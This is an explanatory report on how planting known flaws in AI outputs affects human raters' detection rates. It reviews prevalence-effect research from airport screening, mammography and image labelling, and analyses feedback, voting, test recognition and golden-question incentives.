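The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. They also explain that a comparison varying only prevalence is impractical, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% would require reading thousands of normal mammograms. The 30% figure also has a wide Wilson interval,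 from 19% to 44%, because it is based on only 50 cancers.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the effect in professional screeners too. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the newly trained officers searched five sets of bags, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth. The officers detected more of them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice may account for part of the gain, since the fourth set came after three others.

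In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) analysed millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in bags. Players were very poor at finding items that hardly ever appeared. This matters for audits because even a common class of flaws contains rare types. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of cases show a cancer but one particular sign of cancer appears in fewer than 0.05%.

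### How far people move their criterion

If sensitivity stays the same, the change in the miss rate gives the change in the criterion. In the 2007 luggage experiment, the miss rate rose from 20% to 46%, which corresponds to a criterion shift of 0.74. An ideal observer with d′ = 2 would shift by 1.95 between the experiment's two prevalences, so people made about 38% of the ideal shift.

The radiologists shifted their criterion less. The four error rates that Evans and colleagues report imply that it was 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the session, about 15% of the ideal shift. They also imply that d′ was lower in the clinic, at 1.4 instead of 1.8, so the criterion may not explain the whole difference in error rates. The drop in d′ is uncertain because the two false positive rates were so close and because the clinic's figure pools fourteen readers with different habits.

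### Giving up the search sooner

A rater can also miss a flaw by stopping the search before reaching it. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a model by Wolfe and Van Wert with two thresholds. One is the criterion, and the other is a quitting threshold that determines how long a person searches before deciding there is nothing to find. When targets are rare, long searches seldom turn up anything, so people give up sooner.

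In the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, observers at 1% prevalence were faster on average to say that a display had no target than to report one. This is very unusual in visual search, because checking everything normally takes longer than finding one thing. Similarly, the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls.

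Quitting early isn't the whole explanation either. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which Wolfe and Van Wert raised target prevalence to 98%. If people simply gave their most frequent answer too fast, they should have rushed to say "target present". They made more false alarms but didn't answer faster.

A higher criterion doesn't change a rater's measured sensitivity (d′), but early quitting lowers it. For example, a rater who misses 20% of flaws in the parts they read, but reads only 80% of each output, will miss 36% of flaws overall (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Lyu and colleagues found small drops in d′ at low prevalence in some conditions, such as from 2.59 to 2.33, and suggest that early quitting may be the reason. Auditors could check for early quitting directly by recording how long raters spend on each output and where in the output they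 miss flaws.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison had a low-prevalence condition, where targets appeared on 1% to 30% of trials, and a medium-prevalence condition, where they appeared on 40% to 60%.

The average effect on the criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is very large by the usual standards of psychology. The minus sign means that people demanded less evidence at medium prevalence than at low prevalence. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so this result doesn't mean that c fell by 1.80. The average effect on sensitivity was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), so prevalence had no reliable effect on how well people told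 targets from non-targets.

Results varied so widely that Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a criterion effect anywhere between −3.50 and −0.10. They tested several possible reasons for the variation, and two made a reliable difference. Observers who learned after every trial whether they had been right shifted their criterion more than observers who got no feedback (by about 0.97 on the g scale), and shifts were larger when the gap between the two prevalences was larger. The type of image, the time limit and whether the observers were professionals made no reliable difference.

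These two findings came from 24 regressions, and about one in twenty such tests gives a significant result by chance, so neither finding is conclusive alone. Separate experiments do support the finding on feedback. The analysis also found no effect of feedback given only at the end of a block of trials, but all six estimates for that came from one publication.

The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers don't publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a likelier explanation, and they doubt that unpublished results could overturn the effect. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications lacked the necessary data.

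### From 1% to 6%

If 1% of outputs are already flawed, planting flaws in 5% of outputs raises the share of flawed outputs that raters see to about 6%. None of the 62 comparisons tested a change that small, because each included a condition near 50%. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were above 10% or below 1%. The effect of ordinary planting rates therefore depends on how the share of flaws caught changes between the tested prevalences.

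Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted roughly in proportion to the gap in percentage points, by 0.054 on the g scale for each point. If that held for gaps of any size, a five-point rise would move the criterion by only 0.27, and planting flaws at 5% would hardly matter. But the gaps in their data ran from 25 to 48 points, so the five-point estimate is extrapolated from much larger gaps.

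The signal detection formula depends on the odds of a flaw, (1 − q)/q, and predicts that the same five points matter much more when flaws are rare. Two findings favour this view. Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship in their game data, which means that detection depends on how many times more common an item becomes. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) also ran a version of their experiment with several kinds of target. Observers missed 11% of targets that appeared on 44% of trials, 25% of those that appeared on 10%, and 52% of those that appeared on 1%. The step from 10% to 1% covers only nine percentage points but cost more detections than the step from 44% to 10%. (The targets shared a session, so this shows the effect of each target's own frequency rather than of the overall prevalence.)

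The next table applies the formula to the invented rater, who misses 45% of flaws and wrongly objects to 2% of sound outputs when natural prevalence is 1% and no flaws are planted. These rates imply a d′ of about 2.2. The table assumes the rater moves either 15% of the ideal distance, like the radiologists, or 38%, like the observers in the luggage experiment.

| Planting rate (s) | Experienced prevalence (q) | Miss rate, 15% of ideal shift | Miss rate, 38% of ideal shift |
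|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 45% | 45% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 43% | 40% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 36% | 24% |

The drop to 35% in the invented audit is within the plausible range for a planting rate of 5%. Even a rate of 1% would lower the miss rate by two to five points, because it doubles the number of flaws the rater sees. On the same assumptions, if Evans and colleagues had not tripled the prevalence by inserting cases, the radiologists would have missed about 34% of cancers rather than 30%. Evans and colleagues considered that increase too small to matter. All of these figures depend on the assumptions that results on images apply to other work and that raters notice how common flaws are.

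### When nobody tells the rater the right answer

People who judge hundreds of items without feedback know how often they have answered yes, but not which of their answers were misses or false alarms. Experiments in which people classify one item at a time, rather than search a crowded image, show that this lack of feedback can reverse the prevalence effect.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while a group with a constant share did not change. The change was in the middle of the range, where the colour was ambiguous.

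The effect, which Levari and colleagues call prevalence-induced concept change, was hard to prevent. It occurred even when they told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and even when they paid participants to be consistent. It also occurred with computer-generated faces that varied in how threatening they looked. In another study, they raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, much as an auditor raises the share of flawed outputs by planting flaws. Participants then became less willing to call a dot blue.

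Lyu and colleagues tested whether feedback determines which way people's judgments shift. In their first experiment, 51 people judged dots in two sessions of 600 trials each. The share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 trials and 10% for the rest. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right in one session, and got no feedback in the other. When blue became rare, they called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave the same pattern for people who did the session without feedback first. Those who did the feedback session first kept their high criterion in the session without feedback, so their shift did not reverse.

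Lyu and colleagues propose that people try to behave consistently, but that feedback changes what they monitor. Someone without feedback notices that they are saying "blue" less often, suspects that they have become too strict, and becomes more lenient. Someone with feedback sees that most of their errors are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, and becomes stricter.

In other tasks, removing feedback mostly eliminates the usual effect of low prevalence. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint examiners who, when they got feedback, missed more matches if matches were rare, but showed no effect in either direction without it. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for matching unfamiliar faces and spotting road hazards. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online sample judged pictures of skin lesions. Low prevalence made people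 stricter when they got feedback and slightly more lenient when they didn't, though the second change was not statistically significant.

In the conference poster *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) reports a similar result for searching a display of letters. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Without feedback, 98 other people showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms at 20%.

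Feedback seems to work by teaching people how common the targets are. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* found, in two experiments with 518 people in total, that feedback reduced bias in their answers but didn't improve their sensitivity. People can also learn the prevalence in other ways, as the radiologists did. Nobody told them after each mammogram whether they were right, but they knew from their profession that cancer is rare.

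### What to tell raters about planted flaws

In a silent audit, raters do not learn which outputs the auditor altered or how they did on them. The evidence on feedback suggests that planting will then lower the miss rate by less than in the luggage experiment, where observers got feedback after every trial, and may not lower it at all. If raters behave like Levari's students, planting will make them pass more borderline flaws, because the clear planted flaws make borderline ones look minor by comparison. An auditor who plants only undisputed flaws could easily miss that change, because the flaw library contains no borderline ones.

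Telling raters after each planted flaw whether they caught it is a good way to train them, but they may come to expect far more flaws than there are, because every output they get feedback on was flawed. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with similarly biased feedback. In one, Schwark and colleagues falsely told observers that they had missed targets on some trials that had none. The observers then found more of the rare targets, but according to Lyu and colleagues they also raised more false alarms. In another, exaggerated reports of misses reversed the usual effect in a mammogram task.

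An auditor who gives this kind of feedback should expect the measured miss rate to fall further below the unaudited rate. Including outputs known to be sound makes the feedback more balanced, but if half of the known items are flawed, the rater still gets an inflated impression of how common flaws are. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of giving feedback on only some cases are unknown. The radiologists got a little of this feedback, because they learned that a case had been inserted only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

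A third option is for the auditor to tell raters that some outputs contain planted flaws, and perhaps how many, without saying which ones. In the signal detection model, a rater's criterion depends on how common the rater believes flaws are, so this announcement could shift the criterion before the rater has seen any planted flaws. According to Caruso and colleagues, expectations about prevalence substantially influence how people search. They cite a 2021 study by Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff in which small differences in the initial instructions had a major impact when there was no feedback.

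*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations influence visual search differently depending on whether they come from instructions or from experience. Levari's participants kept shifting their judgments even after a plain warning. So an auditor who announces planted flaws but plants very few can't assume that the announcement alone keeps raters watchful, or that it has no effect on the miss rate.

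A rater's earlier work also affects what they catch. In the skin-lesion study, people who had just finished a low-prevalence block with feedback still needed more evidence to call a lesion diseased in the next block. A rater who has trained with feedback on mostly sound outputs may likewise need more evidence to flag a flaw when a silent audit begins. Two equally skilled raters with different training could then have different miss rates, at least at the start.

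### Text, code and arguments

All of these experiments used images except Levari's last study, in which 84 students decided whether to approve or reject 240 research proposals of 5 to 37 words each. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject ambiguous proposals more often. Prevalence can therefore change judgements of short texts when there is no feedback, but judging whether a proposal is acceptable differs from finding a mistake in it. The argument for a higher criterion applies to any yes-or-no decision under uncertainty, which is a reason to expect a prevalence effect among raters of AI outputs who know that flaws are rare. Its size is unknown, and so is the extent to which such raters stop reading sooner. A rater who works through a program line by line may get clearer evidence of a bug than a screener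 gets of a knife from a glance at an X-ray, in which case the criterion would matter less. But long outputs also give raters more opportunity to skim. A developer could measure both effects by randomly splitting raters into two groups, planting the same flaws at a rate of 1% in one group and 20% in the other, and recording errors and reading times.

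## What planting does to the ratings of everything else

The ordinary outputs in an audited batch still go into training, and the audit can affect how the rater judges them. If planting flaws also helps the rater catch more natural ones, an audit with many planted flaws improves the training data. But planting could help the rater catch only planted flaws, or make the rater object more often to all outputs, flawed or not. In either case, a better audit score would not be evidence of better data.

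In experiments on visual search and medical images, planting helps people find more targets of the kinds that researchers plant. It adds few false alarms when a target is unmistakable once somebody looks at it, but it can add many when targets resemble harmless things.

### Probe trials in a search for letters

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with Michigan State University students. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Each student did a control block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, with no feedback, and another block of 250 such displays with 50 extra ones added. For about half of the students, the extra displays were probe trials, which always contained a T and came at random points in the block. After each probe, the computer circled the T in red.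 In audit terms, the planting rate was 17%, and experienced prevalence rose from 10% to 25%. The other students got their 50 extra displays in a single run halfway through, and only half of those contained a T.

The researchers scored only the 250 ordinary displays. Students found more of the Ts in them when the block included extra displays, and scattered probes helped about as much as the single run. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Students also searched longer before answering that there was no T (3.0 seconds on average instead of 2.8). An auditor would welcome this result, because the known items improved judgements of everything else with no visible downside.

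The second experiment was less encouraging, because students did not improve at all on a letter that never appeared in the probes. The 160 students looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays, and the researchers added 50 probes. Some students got probes of one letter only, some got 80% of one and 20% of the other, and some got equal numbers. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more students improved at finding it in ordinary displays.

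For raters of AI outputs, this means the mix of flaws in the library could affect which natural flaws they catch. Suppose that half of all natural flaws are factual errors and half are omissions, and that a rater misses 45% of both when nothing is planted. The auditor plants only factual errors, and the rater's miss rate falls to 30% for factual errors but stays at 45% for omissions. The auditor will measure a miss rate of 30%, but the rater will miss 37.5% of the natural flaws in the same batch. The training data has improved, but only half as much as the audit suggests, and only for factual errors.

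The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why probes help. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 letters, and 80% of the probes showed one target and 20% the other. Students found 75.6% of the targets in ordinary displays with probes and 68.0% without. With probes, they looked first at letters that resembled the frequent probe. If most probes showed an O, for example, their eyes went to the Qs before the Ls. They did not search more thoroughly, since they looked at about 16.8 letters with probes and 16.5 without before answering that there was no target. They missed a target without looking at it on 12.5% of target displays with probes and 17.8% without, which accounts for most of the gain. Misses of targets they had looked at did not change reliably.

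The fourth experiment, with 81 students and the same 80/20 mix, tested whether probes work without feedback. Across the groups with and without feedback, students found 78.9% of the frequently probed targets in the probe block and 70.5% in the control block. Students without feedback improved only on the frequently probed target, while those with feedback also improved slightly on the other one. That contrast is weak evidence, because the gain from probes did not differ reliably between the two groups.

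This seems to conflict with the studies in which prevalence had little effect unless people got feedback. A likely reason is that students who find a T can see that it is a T, so they learn from the displays how common Ts are. In a silent audit, raters could likewise learn how common a flaw is if it is unmistakable once noticed, such as a wrong date, but not if it is a weak argument.

Letters are also an extreme case, because Becker and colleagues chose targets with no features in common. They suggest that varied probes from one category, such as guns, knives and bombs, might help people find any weapon, but nobody has shown this yet. They also cite field evidence that planting can help with realistic targets. Threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system for projecting fictional threats into X-ray images, compared with airports that had not. Screeners there said the system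 made the work more engaging, so part of the gain may come from better attention in general.

### Decoys, bursts and catch trials

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe two further experiments from the 2007 luggage study by Wolfe and colleagues. One added decoys, common targets meant to help people find rare ones. When observers searched for any kind of tool, they found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, summarise the same study more pessimistically, crediting only one of its seven manipulations, and not the decoys, with raising the detection of rare targets.

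Bursts of frequent targets did work. After 300 training trials, observers checked 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags at 50% prevalence with feedback. The ordinary bags contained 20 targets, and the bursts added 200. Observers then missed targets no more often in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms in the ordinary bags, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Caruso and colleagues explain that observers who get feedback only during bursts use them to estimate the overall prevalence.

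Chen and Howe report that in later studies, bursts lowered the criterion of cervical-cancer screeners and newly trained airport officers, but also raised their sensitivity. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. Still, a guide by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes short bursts of projected threats, spaced further apart, as working just as well. It also warns that the projected images may not look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common.

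Chen and Howe wanted a lasting effect, so they kept prevalence high throughout. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe instead had one person read each image and used the time saved for catch trials, which always contained a target. These raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%, which corresponds to a planting rate of about 42%. The participants, mostly students without medical training, knew about the catch trials and their purpose, and got feedback only on those trials.

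In one experiment, participants looked for a faint T on a noisy background. In the other, they looked for a fuzzy disc that imitated a malignant tumour and had to ignore sharp-edged discs that imitated benign ones. Chen and Howe compared the final decisions on ordinary images under the two protocols and calculated the odds that each measure had really changed:

| Change with catch trials | Odds, letters | Odds, simulated tumours |
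|---|---|---|
| More targets found | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| More false alarms | 6 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| Lower criterion | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Higher sensitivity | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

Catch trials probably helped participants find more targets in both experiments, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that participants became better at telling targets from harmless images. With the simulated tumours, the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial but advised against one.

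The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence. The usual protocol had two first readers for each image, and the catch-trial protocol had one. The rules for the final decision also differed. Under the catch-trial protocol, a reported target counted if either of two reviewers accepted it, which may explain some of the extra false alarms. Still, AI developers also face the choice that Chen and Howe tested, because time a rater spends on planted flaws can't go to second opinions on ordinary outputs.

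The contrast between letters and simulated tumours probably matters for AI outputs. A rater who has checked a quotation against its source can be fairly sure whether it is accurate. For flaws like misquotation, planting can help by directing the rater's attention, as it did in the letter searches. But it is a matter of degree whether a summary is misleading or code is needlessly complicated. A rater who expects more flaws of that kind will find more of them, but will also object to more sound outputs.

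### A field experiment with blood cells

The most direct evidence on training data comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, by Epping and colleagues. They ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast, which is a cancerous cell in this task.

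Two thirds of the pictures were ordinary work. The researchers knew the right answers for these but gave participants no feedback. In every condition, 20% of the ordinary pictures showed a blast. The remaining third were gold images, on which participants saw the right answer after each judgement. Blasts made up 20% of the gold images for some participants and 50% for others. Only the gold images counted towards the prizes, which ranged from $1 to $30.

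When 20% of the gold images showed blasts, individual participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the ordinary work and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% of the gold images showed blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer together. The ordinary work was the same in both conditions, so the share of blasts in the gold images changed how people judged everything else.

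The share of blasts rose from 20% to 50% among the gold images, but only from 20% to 30% among all pictures, because gold images were a third of the total. Participants probably adjusted to the gold images, since only on those could they learn the prevalence from feedback and win money. The experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain in a silent audit with no feedback or prizes.

The researchers then trained neural networks on the labels to recognise blasts. They pooled nine judgements for each picture and tested the networks on pictures not used in training. With yes-or-no judgements and a gold share of 20%, the pooled labels missed 28% of blasts, and the networks trained on them missed 24%. Networks trained on labels from the 50% condition missed significantly fewer blasts and raised slightly more false alarms. The habits that raters picked up from the known items therefore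 carried over to the networks.

A reward model learns from raters' choices in a broadly similar way, so it could pick up these habits too. But blasts made up 20% of the ordinary work here, and the balance between misses and false alarms is very different if only 1% of outputs are flawed.

### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Known items can also improve ratings without changing what raters see. In half of the conditions, Epping and colleagues asked participants for the probability that a picture showed a blast instead of a yes or no. They then corrected these probabilities with the formula

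ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The gold images supplied the values of α and β, since the right answers to them were known. A positive β raises every probability, which helps if people underestimate how likely a blast is. The value of α makes the probabilities more or less extreme.

With a gold share of 20%, correcting each person separately raised the share of blasts that individuals missed to about 60%, although false alarms fell to about 3%. Averaging nine corrected judgements left the probabilities too low. Among pictures with an average between 29% and 43%, which would count as "no blast", about three quarters showed one. The researchers therefore fitted the formula again, to the averages. The pooled labels then missed about 9% of blasts, with false alarms still around 3%. Among networks in the 20% condition, those trained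 on these labels also missed the fewest blasts.

A developer may not need dense planting to get better labels. If raters state how confident they are that an output is flawed, the developer can choose the confidence level at which to reject it by using a pool that contains both known flawed and known sound outputs. The planted flaws in that pool need to resemble natural ones. If they are easier to notice, raters will be more confident about them, and the chosen level will be wrong for natural flaws.

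### When voting makes misses worse

Epping and colleagues also re-analysed two older experiments, with 39 and 57 students, that used the same kind of pictures. Before each block, the students were told what share of the pictures would show a blast. They got feedback during practice but none in the main part, and they still showed the usual prevalence effect. Telling people the prevalence can therefore be enough to produce the effect, at least after practice with feedback.

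When 10% of pictures showed a blast, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. The researchers then randomly drew seven judgements for each picture and took the majority answer. This reduced errors in most conditions, but when only 10% of pictures showed a blast, the majority missed more blasts than the average individual.

The arithmetic is simple if raters make their mistakes independently. The majority of three raters misses a flaw when at least two of them do. If each has a miss rate of m, this happens with probability

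3m² − 2m³

which is higher than m whenever m is between 50% and 100%. Larger groups exaggerate the difference. If each rater misses 55% of flaws, a majority of seven misses 61%. At an individual rate of 45%, the majority of seven misses 39%, and at 35% it misses only 20%.

A moderate change in how individual raters behave can therefore have a large effect on pooled labels. In the invented audit, planting lowered the individual miss rate from 45% to 35%, which would nearly halve how often a majority vote of seven raters misses a flaw. The more the raters miss the same flaws, the smaller the real benefit would be.

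### What one more caught flaw costs

Suppose that a dense audit lowers a rater's miss rate on natural flaws from 45% to 35% and raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 5%. Suppose also that 10 of 1,000 ordinary outputs have a natural flaw. The rater now catches one more flaw on average (6.5 instead of 5.5), but also marks down about 30 more of the 990 sound outputs (50 instead of 20).

The exchange is much better when natural flaws are common:

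| Natural flaws in 1,000 outputs | More flaws caught | More sound outputs marked down | Marked down per flaw caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 5 | 29 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |

If only the rater's criterion changed and their sensitivity stayed the same, the signal detection model would predict a new false alarm rate of about 3.6%, somewhat lower than the invented 5%. At 1% prevalence, the rater would then mark down about 16 more sound outputs for each additional flaw caught. In the letter searches, that number would have been close to zero.

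Whether 30 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does in training. A single approved answer with dangerous medical advice may do more harm than 30 rejected answers that were fine. As with misses, a consistent pattern does more damage than random slips. If raters regularly object to unusual but correct code, for example, the reward model will learn to score such code lower, and the AI system will produce less of it.

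False alarms are easier to find than misses because the rater has marked the outputs. A second person could check everything the rater rejects. In the example with 10 natural flaws, that person would review 56 outputs instead of 25. At fifty minutes each, the pace of OpenAI's code reviewers, the 31 extra reviews would take about 26 hours and confirm one more flaw.

Having three raters vote on every output would help more. Suppose their errors are independent and an output counts as flawed if at least two object. Planting would then lower the pooled miss rate from 43% to 28% and raise the pooled false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.7%. For every 1,000 outputs, the developer would catch 1.4 more flaws and mark down about six more sound outputs. This estimate is optimistic, because raters made suspicious for the same reason will often object to the same sound outputs.

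### When a high score overstates a rater's reliability

If an audit makes raters more watchful, their scores on planted flaws overstate how much they catch in unaudited work. To measure how well results at one prevalence carry over to another, Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a T among Ls, once with a T present in 50% of trials and once with a T present in 10%. The students' average score, their hit rate minus their false alarm rate, was 0.56 at 50% prevalence and 0.40 at 10%. A developer who tested them only at 50% would have overestimated their performance at 10%.

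The test was more useful for ranking students. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, so students who did well at 50% usually also did well at 10%. Chance lowered the correlation somewhat, because each score came from only 27 displays with a target. Even so, a dense test would put some people in the wrong order.

The clearest professional example is the radiologists who read the same mammograms in the clinic and in a session dense with cancers. Wolfe warned in an interview with the Boston radio station WBUR (2011) that even their 30% miss rate in the clinic didn't measure how well the hospital's radiologists performed, because the researchers had chosen many difficult cases. The high prevalence in a dense test can therefore make people look too good, while difficult cases can make them look too bad, and the auditor can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

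The score can also be too high even for the audited batch. This happens if the library of planted flaws omits types that occur naturally, because planting draws raters' attention to the types in the library. It also happens if raters can tell which flaws are planted, since they can then catch those without reading the other outputs more carefully. And if the score counts only the flaws caught, raters can raise it by objecting to more outputs, flawed or not.

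Epping and colleagues recommend using separate sets of known items to measure raters and to train them. The measuring set should have the same prevalence of flaws as ordinary work, while the developer can choose the prevalence in the training set to counteract the raters' bias. If natural flaws are rare, the measuring set would take a long time to give a precise result. The two sets also have to be given at different times or to different raters, because the training set will influence how a person judges the measuring set if they work through both together.

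To check whether planting affects the other ratings, an auditor can randomly assign similar raters to batches with and without planted flaws and compare how often they object to unaltered outputs. This doesn't require knowing where the natural flaws are. In the example with 10 natural flaws, the rate would rise from 2.5% without planting to 5.6% with it, and about 650 outputs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Independent reviewers could then check the unaltered outputs that raters in both groups objected to and find out how many of the additional objections were right. If the rate of objections to unaltered outputs hardly changes while raters catch nearly every planted flaw, planting has probably done little to improve the training data.

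## Why planted flaws can be easier to catch than natural ones

In the invented audit, the rater missed 28% of planted flaws but 35% of the natural flaws in the same batch. One possible cause of such a gap is that the rater realises an output is a test and examines it more carefully. The other is that planted flaws may be more obvious than natural ones, or of easier kinds, so the rater catches more of them even without suspecting a test. Better disguise makes tests harder to recognise, but it doesn't make the planted flaws more like natural ones.

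### When a rater recognises a test

Suppose a rater misses a share m of flaws in ordinary work. The rater recognises a share r of the planted flaws as tests and misses only a share m_r of those. The audit will then report, on average,

observed miss rate = (1 − r)m + r·m_r

If m is 45%, r is 30% and m_r is 2%, the audit's estimate is 0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 2%, or about 32%. That is 13 points too low, even though the rater treats 70% of planted flaws like any other output.

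Recognizing that an item is a test lowers the miss rate only if it happens before the rater finds the flaw. A rater who finds a wrong date and then suspects that somebody planted it would have caught it anyway. The signs that lower the miss rate are those a rater can notice without finding the flaw, such as an unusual layout, a topic that doesn't fit the rest of the queue, or an answer the rater remembers from last week.

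Recognising tests can also cause an audit to rank raters in the wrong order. A second rater who misses 40% of flaws and recognises no tests will have a measured miss rate of 40%. This looks worse than the first rater's 32%, even though the second rater is better at the job.

A carefully made flaw can be hard to tell from a natural one. McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to predict whether code had been tampered with, and small models did poorly, though larger ones did steadily better. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a test of how AI systems repair code, experts judged whether each bug was natural or injected by a language model, and there was no evidence that they could reliably tell. But those experts judged bugs individually, while a rater in a long audit can also draw on memory of earlier items.

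### How quickly a flaw library runs out

If each rater sees each planted flaw only once, a library of K flaws lasts for K/s outputs per rater, where s is the planting rate. A library of 100 flaws lasts for 10,000 outputs at 1%, 2,000 at 5% and 500 at 20%.

This assumes that the auditor uses every flaw in the library once before reusing any. If the auditor instead picks at random from all 100 flaws each time, a repeat is more likely than not by the thirteenth planted flaw, and about 37 of the first 100 will be repeats.

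The next table shows what can happen when an auditor runs out of new flaws to plant. The rater reviews 4,000 outputs, and the auditor starts repeating flaws once all 100 in the library have appeared. The rater misses 45% of flaws in ordinary work. They recognise 60% of the repeated flaws and miss 2% of the ones they recognise. The table leaves out the prevalence effect to isolate the effect of recognition.

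| Planting rate | Planted flaws shown | Repeats | Share recognised (r) | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0 | 0% | 45% |
| 5% | 200 | 100 | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 800 | 700 | 52.5% | 22% |

An auditor can detect this problem by scoring repeats separately. In the 5% row, the rater would miss 45% of the flaws the first time they were shown and 19% the second time. Discarding the repeats would remove the error, but the auditor would then have only 100 observations, however long the audit ran.

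Some annotation platforms limit how much work each contributor can do so that no one sees the same test question twice. According to *Quality Management*, Appen's lesson for customers, every page of 5 to 10 items contains one test question, and contributors must stop once they have seen all the test questions in a job. With 100 test questions, each contributor can therefore complete at most 500 to 1,000 items, depending on page size.

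Several raters can share a library of planted flaws, because a flaw one rater has seen is still new to the others. This works less well if the raters discuss what they've seen. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers can collectively identify gold questions when a large batch contains only a few, and the questions then stop working as a check.

Language models can write planted flaws quickly, but the flaws may be less varied than their number suggests. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) used a model to inject bugs into correct AI-written programs for an introductory programming course. Students saw almost 3,000 injected bugs in five exercises, but only 440 distinct changes remained after the researchers merged trivial variants. Typical changes made a loop run one step too far or a counter go up by two instead of one. A rater who had seen a dozen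 such bugs could learn to check loops and counters first, and would then do well on the other planted bugs without recognising any particular program.

### Golden questions and effort

Raters have more reason to look for tests when their pay depends on the results. Liu and colleagues analyse this situation with a principal–agent model, which economists use when an employer (the principal) can't observe how hard a worker (the agent) is trying. The company announces a contract that pays every annotator a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator's effort, as estimated from n golden questions, passes a threshold. Each annotator then decides how carefully to work by weighing the expected pay against the effort required.

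If annotators always worked equally hard, the chance that someone whose effort was above the threshold failed through bad luck would shrink exponentially as the number of golden questions, n, grew. But annotators can adjust their effort, and when the test is very accurate, someone far above the threshold is almost certain to get the bonus and can ease off at little risk. The annotator's best choice is to stay just above the threshold, by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n/n).

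The company can raise the threshold to get the effort it wants, but annotators will still end up close to the new threshold, where luck decides some of the results. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, and that in some cases no contract of this kind can do better. Going from 100 golden questions to 1,000 would cut the variance to about a quarter. If effort were fixed, by contrast, an annotator's chance of failing could fall from 1% with 100 questions to practically zero with 1,000.

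The company could also pay in proportion to the average score. Its loss from being unable to observe effort would then shrink faster, in proportion to 1/n, but it would have less control over how much effort annotators put in.

This result is about pay decisions, and real raters may not calculate so precisely. The sampling error of an estimated miss rate still shrinks with the square root of the number of planted flaws. But a developer who plants flaws mainly to award bonuses may gain less from extra flaws than the usual statistics suggest.

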